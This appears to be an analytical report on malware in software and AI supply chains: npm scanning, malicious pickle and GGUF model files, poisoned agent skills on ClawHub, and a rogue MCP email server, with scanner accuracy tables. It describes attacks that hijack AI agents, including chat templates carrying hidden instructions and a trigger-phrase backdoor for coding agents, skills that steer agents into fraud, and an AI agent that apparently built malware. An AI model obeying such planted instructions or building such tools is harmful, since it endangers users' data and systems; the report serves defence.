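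Download counts are only a rough guide to harm, because mirrors and automated systems account for many downloads and one person may download a package repeatedly. But removing a package from a registry does not delete copies elsewhere. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors after npm had taken them down.

Comparable figures for npm are harder to find. OpenSourceMalware, a site that documents malicious packages, says in *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* that these packages stayed available for anywhere from six minutes to six weeks before removal. It also says that thousands of packages already reported as malicious were still on npm.

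### Does scanning earlier catch more?

OpenSourceMalware welcomed npm's new scan but doubted that it would catch more malware. It pointed out that npm was already scanning every version and that large attacks had still got through. One of these, Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 1,000 npm packages. OpenSourceMalware argued that the same scanner would still miss malware if npm ran it earlier. GitHub has not said whether the scanner is the same, but it has not announced a better one.

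Running the same scanner before release does not by itself raise its recall, but it can reduce harm. Suppose 300 malicious packages arrive in a day and the scanner catches 60%. Under the old system, people could install the 180 it caught until a reviewer confirmed the detection and npm removed them. Under the new one, nobody can install those 180, though the other 120 are as dangerous as before. OpenSourceMalware accepts this point and calls scanning before release the right design.

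The harm this prevents depends on how many people used to download the 180 packages before npm removed them. That number may be close to zero for obscure packages, but it could be tens of thousands for one as popular as LiteLLM, provided the scanner recognises the malware.

According to the article, a five-minute decision also contradicts GitHub's earlier insistence on human review. The two are compatible if npm publishes most packages automatically and reviewers take longer over the ones it holds. GitHub has not explained whether a person must approve every block. The rules for dual-use packages suggest that GitHub expects the scanner to flag some legitimate tools. A false alarm also harms publishers more than it used to, because a harmless package now waits for review instead of staying available. This delay matters most when the new version fixes a security flaw.

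Timings by Guo and colleagues suggest that five minutes allows more than a quick static scan, though OpenSourceMalware also argues that it allows little else. Packj took 18 seconds on average to run a package and watch it, and SocketAI, which questions a language model repeatedly, took under two and a half minutes. With enough computers, npm could fit either into five minutes, but not a long period of observation. Liu and colleagues' 60-second test of agent skills showed that a short run can leave a lot untriggered.

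Guo and colleagues found that 80% of npm malware made no attempt to avoid detection, and they attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. If they are right, a scanner that does well at first may catch less as attackers adapt.

There is little evidence yet of how well the scan works. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (October 2026) reported on eight malicious packages that had passed 40,000 downloads. They count as misses by the new scan only if they reached npm after it began, and GitHub has not given a start date. A fair test would be to divide the number of malicious packages npm blocks by that number plus the number outside researchers find later, which would give an upper limit on recall. Researchers can already count the misses they find, but GitHub has not published how many packages it blocks.

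## Malicious code hidden in model files

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them, much as some npm packages run code during installation. The person loading the model may not notice, because the model can still work normally afterwards.

### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects and the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Most supply data, such as a number or a name, but some fetch a function from the software on the user's computer or call that function on the data.

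Harmless model files also need instructions that fetch and call functions, for example to create an empty table of weights with given dimensions. A malicious file can use the same instructions to fetch a function that runs system commands and pass it a command the attacker chose. In an example from Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, loading an altered file first runs the added code, which prints a message, and then returns the data the user expected.

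Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a safer alternative, stores only numbers and labels, such as the name and shape of each table. Loading a file copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader also rejects any file with data left over after the declared tables, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

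Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 model file formats by risk in *Models Are Codes*. Pickle and four similar Python formats could run any code when loaded. Four TensorFlow and Keras formats could run code in some circumstances. For example, a Keras model can include a Lambda layer, a custom Python function saved with the model. The researchers knew of no way to inject code through the other six formats, which include safetensors and GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers.

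### How common pickle still is

In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that more than 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 newer repositories, the folders that hold each model's files. All dated from between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

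Pickle has probably become less common, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline because the later study covered only new and popular repositories. Many older pickle files are presumably still on the hub, so pickle's share across all models is probably above 9.3%.

### What happens when Hugging Face flags a file

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The scan can take a few minutes, and a file with no result may still be waiting for one, so files can appear on the site before they are checked. If the scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it. The documentation does not mention blocking downloads, so a flag appears to be only a warning. npm's new scan is stricter because nobody can install a package until the scan finishes.

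Hugging Face runs two scans of its own. One uses the antivirus program ClamAV. The other lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and displays the list with anything suspicious highlighted. Hugging Face warns that this second scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that its lists of safe and unsafe functions are maintained on a best-effort basis. Hugging Face also says in its documentation that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, says the program can now detect them in common types of model file.

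Outside companies also scan files on the Hugging Face hub. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether the code is malicious, since, according to Hugging Face, such code often has a legitimate purpose. VirusTotal (2025) shares its results with the hub, which displays them on each file's page.

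These labels can be wrong for both harmless and malicious files. In tests described in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), JFrog's scanner marked harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained Lambda layers. Two malicious Skops files received the overall label "Safe" even though none of the hub's scanners supported the format.

### How many malicious models researchers have found

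Zhao and colleagues ran their own scanner for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face. They found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a similar format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. They also checked 6,578 scripts that load datasets and found nine malicious ones, including one that stole passwords from Chrome.

Some of the malicious code came from researchers demonstrating an attack, so there were fewer real attacks than cases of malicious code. It was not always clear which cases were demonstrations. One account uploaded ten models marked "for research use", but loading them gave an outside server control of the user's machine.

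Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Fewer users may have been affected, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the hub held 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so the five amount to about one in 45,000. Hugging Face later disabled all five.

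This lower rate does not show that Hugging Face has become safer, because the five are all GGUF models and most of the malware in the earlier study was in pickle files. A single-day scan also misses anything the hub has already removed. Two days before Düzgün's scan, 13 repositories from one attacker appeared on Hugging Face, which disabled them the same day.

Both rates are far below the base rate of at least 0.18% that *MalGuard* found on PyPI, so a model scanner needs an even lower false positive rate than a package scanner to achieve the same precision.

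### How accurate the scanners are

Most pickle scanners classify a file by the names of the functions it imports. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that also checks how the file uses those functions. DITTO simulates loading the file without running any risky function and records each step. It then discards the routine steps and asks a language model whether the rest look like an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model.

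The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. The last two columns of the table cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read, out of 1,051 | False positive rate | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
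| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

ModelScan missed seven of the malicious files it read. Its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it read 83 of the 92 malicious files and caught 76. If the nine unread files also count as misses, its recall was about 83%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also failed to read at least seven malicious files. A hub would stop the attack if it treated files its scanner cannot read as suspicious, but not if it left them unlabelled.

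PickleScan has also missed malware outside the test. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the hub that PickleScan had not flagged. ReversingLabs blamed PickleScan's reliance on a list of known dangerous functions, which cannot keep up with new attacks.

Many of the false alarms come from one Python function, getattr, which looks up a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, routinely uses it to rebuild the model when its file is loaded. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of getattr in pickle models and found no attacks among them.

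Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. It had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories: 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 files labelled unsafe and found them all harmless. Malware is probably rarest in popular repositories, so the unsafe label may be right more often elsewhere. The researchers did not inspect the files labelled safe, so the share of malicious files that the scan catches is unknown.

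Even DITTO would raise many false alarms across a whole hub. Zhao and colleagues found 76 malicious models among about 362,600 in pickle or similar formats. At the rates in the table, DITTO would catch all 76 but also flag about 2,500 harmless models, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. PickleScan would flag about 104,000 harmless models. These estimates are rough because Hugging Face had no scan result for about 70% of the harmless test files, and those files may be unusual in other ways.

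DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage, so the disagreement was partly about whether a harmless demonstration of an attack should count as malicious.

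### Safer ways to load pickle files

A restricted loader is software on the user's computer that lets a pickle file call only approved functions. It can stop an attack that every scanner on the hub has missed, because it does not need to recognise the attack. PyTorch has restricted loading this way by default since version 2.6. Fickling can also enforce a list of approved functions during loading, as Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes.

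But harmless models fail to load if they need a function that is not on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a restricted loader that, according to Qin and colleagues, refused 51 of 252 harmless models (20%) in the paper's own evaluation, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. A user who needs one of these models must find a copy in another format or turn the protection off.

The choice of approved functions makes a large difference. Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file in the scanner comparison because its default list permits only a few basic Python functions.

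### What a data-only format leaves

Loading weights from a safetensors file does not run code from the file. But a repository usually contains other files too, and some of them can do harm.

Malicious code can be hidden in the custom Python files that developers of unusual models often include to define how the model works. Hugging Face's software runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model that used such files to steal passwords and access keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built the model and published its own keys when it tested the code on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a repository with custom code but no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Both were among the 13 repositories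 that Hugging Face disabled that day, and JFrog found no victims other than the agent.

Flaws in loading software can defeat this safeguard. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Each let a malicious repository run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

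Hubs are exposed to such flaws too, because they open the files people upload. Attackers used a malicious dataset to run code in Hugging Face's own data-processing system and steal cloud credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The company found no evidence that the attackers had altered any public models.

Another risk is the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text a language model reads. GGUF files contain the template, while safetensors models keep it in a separate file. In the malicious models Düzgün found, the templates added instructions the user could not see.

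In one campaign, the template made the model ask users to run a command, which started a Windows program hidden in the model file. The attacker added these instructions days after uploading the first model. A safetensors file could not have held the hidden program, but the template could still have made the model ask users to run a different command. In the other campaign, the template contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script when a trigger phrase appeared. This is a backdoor, even though the attacker had not changed the weights. A vetter can at least read a template, just as they can read a skill's instructions.

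A backdoor trained into the weights contains no code to read, so a safetensors file that carries one would pass every scan for malicious code.

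## How accurately scanners judge agent skills and tool servers

ClawHub's first large malicious campaign became known in early February 2026. The security company Koi named it ClawHavoc and counted 341 malicious skills, a figure that later rose to 824 as the hub grew, according to Koc and colleagues. Many of the skills listed a fake required tool and directed the user or agent to another site to get it. The download was malware, often a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42 describes one publisher that put the same malware in most of the skills on its account.

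ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, under rules adopted that month, ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked downloads of malicious ones and rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

VirusTotal is now one of several sources of evidence for ClawScan, the language-model review that gives each skill its verdict. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents are consistent with each other. It also considers whether the skill discloses those powers and whether users would expect them. ClawHub publishes an audit page for each skill and lets publishers download the scan results for a blocked version. ClawHub also checks publishers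 for signs of abuse every day and can suspend accounts automatically.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had still got through. Three delivered data-stealing malware for Macs. A fourth posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token before anyone else.

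The Mac malware should have been easier to catch than the last two schemes, which an antivirus engine could hardly be expected to recognise. Two of the three Mac malware skills used the same kind of fake setup step as more than 300 skills in the original campaign. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed the third in March, yet it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, on 1 June, so these misses do not count against the newer combination of scanners.

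### What other hubs check

Yang and colleagues compared the scanners that skill hubs use. Some scanners have public source code, so outsiders can study how they produce their verdicts.

| Hub | Scanners | Public source code |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Yes |
| SkillMD | Its own rules, Cisco's skill-scanner, SkillSpector | Yes |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket | No |
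| SkillsMP, skills.rest | None | – |

The scanners on skills.sh run only on their makers' servers, and Yang and colleagues did not test them. One of those makers, Snyk, reports in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that its detectors for the most serious category of problem caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

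This test was easy in both respects. The malicious sample included only skills that Snyk's own scan had already flagged, so any that the scan overlooked could not count as misses. Popular skills are also less likely than obscure ones to look suspicious. A sample of 100 is also small, so a scanner that wrongly flags 3% of legitimate skills would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100.

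Companies that make agents have less control over skills than Apple has over iPhone apps. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, another version of the paper on their audit of 98,380 skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that none of these companies ran a central registry covering all the skills in use as of January 2026. They cite a survey of OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT. The survey found that 2,051 of 755,297 items (0.27%) broke the rules. It covered only items in the store, so it does not show how many OpenAI had rejected.

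### One skill, three kinds of scanner

Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its instructions look ordinary until the last step, which is to upload the user's file to an outside address for "validation".

A scanner with fixed rules searches the files for known patterns, such as code that reads passwords or phrases that tell an agent to ignore its instructions. ClawHub's rule engine gives each match a severity and converts the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. This takes about a twentieth of a second. The rules may catch an upload step that includes a familiar command but miss one written in plain English.

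A scanner can also use a language model as a judge. Cisco's skill-scanner applies its rules, then sends the skill's contents to a model in a single prompt that requests a list of security problems and their severity. The model can identify an upload as unnecessary for summarising a spreadsheet. The scanner blocks the skill if it has any finding of high or critical severity, so the attack would still get through if the model rated the upload as a medium risk.

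The model in skill-scanner can add findings but cannot remove any that the rules produced, so it can only increase the number of false alarms. In SkillSpector, a second model pass reviews all findings and discards those it cannot confirm. This can reduce false alarms but can also remove correct findings.

The third kind of scanner is an agent that investigates the skill in several steps. AI-Infra-Guard first reads and searches the files to learn what the skill is for. It then compares the skill's description with what the skill does. Last, it reviews its own findings and drops those it considers mistaken. In the spreadsheet example, it would probably notice the upload in the second step, but it could still drop the finding in the third if it accepted validation as part of the skill's job.

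### How accurate the scanners are

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Four of the scanners can use a language model, and they ran each of these with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The ranges in the table show how much the results varied between models.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
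| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 scored best on a combined measure of precision and recall. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Skill-vetter is itself a skill, a checklist that a coding agent follows to inspect other skills, and no hub runs it. Among the scanners that hubs use, skill-scanner with the same model scored best, missing 4.9% of malicious skills and flagging 17.8% of harmless ones.

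The 7.4% catch rate applies only to ClawHub's rules, not to the hub as a whole. OpenClaw says rule matches are evidence for ClawScan's review and do not block a skill by themselves. A rule engine that catches little but raises no false alarms can still be useful as one input to that review.

Adding a language model improved recall for both scanners that can run without one. Results also depended on which model was used, and no single model was best. SkillSpector caught the most malware with GPT-5.4, but skill-vetter flagged 30.8% of harmless skills with that model, nearly five times its rate with Qwen3.6.

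Cost is not much of an obstacle. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so checking all 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' snapshot would cost around $80. Using GPT-5.4 instead would cost about $34,000 and, on these results, work less well.

Model-based scanners can give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran them three times with Qwen3.6 on the same skills. On one collection of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once for 64% of them, SkillSpector for 57%, skill-vetter for 33% and skill-scanner for 16%. Overall accuracy barely changed because new mistakes replaced old ones, so a scanner's stable accuracy does not mean its verdict on a particular skill is repeatable.

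### Why scanners make mistakes

Of the 2,790 false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined, the largest share, 36%, came from skills that handled passwords, access keys or local settings. In nearly half of that 36%, the skill was only logging in to its own service or sending data where the user had asked. One skill that makes phone calls was blocked for sending its access key to the company that had issued it.

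Another 19% of mistaken findings concerned potentially exploitable code, most of which used only local inputs. A further 12% concerned differences between what a skill declared and what it did. Some of these differences were real but came from poor documentation rather than an attack. Scanners also flagged firm instructions as attempts to hijack the agent, and in one case a model flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings.

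About 6% of the mistaken findings arose because a scanner could not inspect the whole skill and treated that as a sign of malice. Yang and colleagues recommend recording such cases as uncertain. A hub can still refuse these skills without calling their authors attackers. For instance, according to OpenClaw, ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python files until Tencent fixes a flaw in AI-Infra-Guard.

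When rule-based scanners missed an attack, they had usually failed to recognise it, either because no rule covered it or because the harmful step was written in ordinary language. Scanners with language models, by contrast, had identified the harmful behaviour in 64–90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, but still let the skill through.

Scanners sometimes detected harmful behaviour but rated it too minor to block or dismissed it for other reasons. More than half of skill-vetter's misses were skills whose harmful instructions it had detected but dismissed because the files contained no program to carry them out. An agent can carry out written instructions itself, so reasoning that might suit an ordinary software package doesn't suit a skill. AI-Infra-Guard found that a financial skill was biasing company valuations but dismissed this as a compliance issue.

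Blocking on less serious findings would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. In skillscan-security, for example, a medium-severity warning about undeclared network access appeared on 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones.

Better instructions helped more. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter not to excuse an attack on grounds like these, and not to treat ordinary logins and installations as attacks. With GPT-5.4, its false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from an average of 66 to 9, and its misses among 150 malicious skills fell from 11 to 6.

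The same experiment also tested a collection of skills that had played no part in the earlier analysis. There, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%, compared with only 7.0% in the main test. The new instructions made it slightly worse. GPT-5.4 did better on the new collection, missing 34% with the original instructions and 21% with the new ones. A scanner's ranking on one set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

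### Results on real skills

Only two of the seven main collections came from real hubs. Together they contained 243 malicious and 53 harmless skills. The published scores imply that, with Qwen3.6, skill-scanner caught about 97% of the real malicious skills but flagged 42% of the harmless ones, while skill-vetter caught about 92% and flagged about 17%. With this model, the main problem on real skills was false alarms.

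The 53 harmless skills were unusually hard to judge. Other researchers had labelled all of them malicious before Yang and colleagues reviewed them, so scanners should flag ordinary skills less often. But results from ClawHub suggest that the main test made at least one scanner look more accurate than it is. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the roughly 85,000 ClawHub skills with usable results. In the test, it flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills when it used a language model.

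Part of this gap comes from the researchers excluding skills with legitimate purposes but risky behaviour, and skills whose intent was unclear. They did so because the scanners do not distinguish these from malicious skills. A hub receives many such skills and has to decide how to handle them.

Recall on real malware also depended heavily on the model the scanner used. Yang and colleagues upheld 95 of the malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' audit. Skill-scanner caught 92% of these with Qwen3.6 and 39% with GPT-5.4. AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% with Qwen3.6 and under 10% with DeepSeek-V4.

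A single attacker may explain some of these swings. Liu and colleagues attributed 85 of their original 157 skills to one actor who used the same template to imitate different brands. If many of those are among the 95, a model's detection rate will depend largely on whether it flags that template.

ClawHub's rules did better on real attacks than the overall figure suggests. Of the 66 malicious skills they caught, 61 came from one of the two real collections, where their recall was 41%. They caught none of the 95 skills in the other real collection and under 1% of the invented skills. One would expect this pattern from rules written in response to particular campaigns.

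### When scanners disagree

ClawHub's scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found 35,600 skills that VirusTotal, the hub's rules or SkillSpector had flagged. For 82% of these, only one scanner had flagged the skill, and all three had flagged just 468.

Much of the disagreement arises because VirusTotal looks for known malware and SkillSpector for risky instructions and permissions. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills. It gave its highest risk score to a skill that only copied meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. ClawScan rated that skill clean because the skill disclosed what it did.

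VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged 14 and had produced no result for the other 192, so it flagged every one of these skills that it had assessed. The gap between the two tools therefore comes mostly from missing data, though Koc and colleagues take it as evidence that the tools detect different kinds of risk.

Agreement with ClawScan is also weak evidence of accuracy, because ClawScan sees the scanners' results before it reaches a verdict.

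In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used human judgements instead. Two reviewers examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills. The table compares the skills the reviewers thought needed attention with the rest.

| Scanner | Recall for skills needing review | Share of other skills flagged | Precision |
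|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Rules | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

These recall figures are much lower than most of those in Yang and colleagues' test, but they measure something different. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, such as a risk to privacy or money, even if the skill was not malicious. The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the pool met this standard, far above any estimate of how many skills are malicious. It is unfair to fault VirusTotal for missing a privacy problem in a skill that contains no malware.

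The reviewers thought 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed attention, so a hub that has people review only flagged skills could miss skills like these. The pool left out newer and recently updated skills, because Xiong and Zhang could use only skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March.

### Why the figures differ between studies

Testing a scanner on newly written malicious skills can make it seem less effective than it is. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) uploaded 91 malicious skills to VirusTotal, which flagged none of them. The researchers had made 81 of the skills by adding harmful steps to popular harmless ones, using dummy addresses and fake passwords for safety. Antivirus engines depend heavily on recognising files and addresses from earlier attacks, which newly written test skills don't contain.

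The result shows that VirusTotal is poor at spotting new attacks written as instructions. It may still be useful to ClawHub, where it flagged most of the skills that the hub judged malicious. However, ten of the 91 test skills were based on malicious or unsafe ones from ClawHub, and VirusTotal missed those too.

A test can also favour a scanner built by the test's own designers. On the same skills, four scanners based on earlier tools caught between 26 and 50 of the 91. A language-model judge that Zhuang and colleagues wrote caught 80 and flagged 2 of 50 harmless skills. They based its prompt on attacks seen on OpenClaw and on experts' ideas of plausible attacks, and they designed the test skills from similar material. The judge's advantage might shrink on attacks that someone else designed.

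What counts as a flag can matter more than which scanner is used. Three studies tested Cisco's scanner without a language model. Yang and colleagues counted only high or critical findings, and the scanner caught 36% of malicious skills and flagged 12% of harmless ones. Zhuang and colleagues' version caught 29% and flagged 10%. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, counted any alert, and the scanner caught 91% but flagged 55% of harmless skills (33 of 60).

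When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small language model to Cisco's scanner, it flagged 40 of the 60. Yang and colleagues had found a rate of about 17% with larger models. The two studies also used different skills and different rules for reaching a verdict, so model size is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Running the skill

Truong-Le and colleagues built a scanner that also runs the skill. It first checks the skill's files against a set of rules. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then tries the skill in isolation for up to five minutes, using harmless dummy files. The agent carries out safe steps and refuses dangerous ones, recording what each refused step would have done. Other software logs the programs, files and network connections involved. Finally, a group of language-model agents reviews this evidence and gives a verdict.

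The researchers repeated the last stage with different kinds of evidence to find out what each added. The test used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the final stage | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and evidence from running it | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

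Evidence from running the skills made the largest difference, raising recall from 68% to 79% and cutting false alarms from 21 to 5. On their own, rule matches made the final stage too cautious, but they helped it catch five more malicious skills when combined with evidence from the run.

It is less clear whether running the skills caused the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 had to read each skill to run it, and its record of what it refused became part of the evidence. The final stage used smaller models, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model reading the instructions. The researchers could have tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to review the skills without running them.

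A five-minute trial also has the same limits as other dynamic analysis, and Truong-Le and colleagues accept that a skill isn't necessarily safe because it did nothing harmful in one run. The test was also small, with 5 false alarms among 60 harmless skills, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub in its first weeks are high but vary widely. Koi found that 12% of the skills it audited were malicious, and Unit 42 cites an analysis by the security company Bitdefender that put the share at about 17%. Snyk's researchers confirmed only 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%.

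The confirmed figure is low partly because Snyk's team ran out of time to check all 534 skills (13.4%) in which its detectors had found critical problems. If most of those were malicious, Snyk's estimate would be close to Koi's. All three estimates are well above the 0.3% of skills that ClawScan judged malicious at the end of May.

Liu and colleagues confirmed an even smaller share of skills as malicious, 0.16% of 98,380. The share falls to 0.10% when counting only the 95 skills whose malicious label Yang and colleagues upheld. The skills came from skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index skills from public GitHub repositories.

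The next table uses these base rates to estimate how often a flag would be right. It applies the precision formula from the first section to all 98,380 skills, with the accuracy rates from the tests above. The last column assumes that only 95 of the skills were malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, out of 157 | Harmless skills flagged | Precision | Precision with 95 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
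| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 146 | 6,200 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 149 | 17,500 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| The scanner that also runs skills | 133 | 8,200 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Zhuang and colleagues' judge | 138 | 3,900 | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Even with the best of these scanners, about 96% of flagged skills would not be malicious. A hub that blocked every flagged skill would turn away thousands of honest authors to stop fewer than 150 malicious skills. Having people review skill-vetter's flags instead would take more than 1,000 hours at ten minutes per flag.

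ClawHub's rules raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only 591 harmless skills, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, the rules would flag nearly 500 harmless skills. They would catch about 12 of the 157 malicious ones, so their precision would be about the same as skill-vetter's.

The same arithmetic makes ClawHub's warnings hard to use. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills suspicious in May. Even if 500 of them were malicious, that would be only 2% of the skills flagged. Koc and colleagues say the label means users should review a skill before trusting it. Few users are equipped to do that, and they often have no feedback from other users to go on. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments.

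All these estimates assume that recall stays constant, but it falls when attackers adapt to the scanners a hub uses.

### Tool servers

The accuracy figures above are for skills, and none of these tests measured how well scanners judge MCP servers. Remote servers would be the hardest to judge, because a hub may never have access to their code. Some scanners do check skills for related problems. SkillSpector's two most common types of warning on ClawHub concern MCP. It flagged 9,641 skills for requesting more access than they need and 5,084 for tool descriptions that could manipulate an agent. Koc and colleagues treat these as warnings about risk, and ClawScan judged nearly half of the skills flagged for excess access to be clean.

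Agents themselves are not a dependable second line of defence. Zhuang and colleagues also gave agents ordinary tasks while the malicious skills were installed. Attacks that misused MCP connections were among the most likely to succeed, because they looked like normal setup work. Across all kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code, blocked 56 of the 91, but 33 succeeded.

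## Packages and plugins that turn harmful after approval

A reviewer approves the files that exist on the day of the review. Users may later run different files, because packages and plugins get updates, change hands and load material from elsewhere.

### A new version from the same author

In September 2025, an MCP server called postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through the mail service Postmark. According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the server's developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

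The earlier versions contained no malicious code for a reviewer to find. However, Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so a reviewer who checked with the company would have learned that the package was an imitation.

A reviewer who compared version 1.0.16 with the previous one would have easily seen the change, a single new line containing an email address. Koi's software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. Comparing versions takes much less time than reviewing a whole package, but a hub has to do it for every update.

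The 15 harmless versions may have spanned only two days, although Koi presents them as a long period of earning trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the number of past versions is poor evidence of how well users have tested a package.

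The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the server, based on 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News (2025) reported only 1,643 downloads in total, and some of those probably came from mirrors and automated systems.

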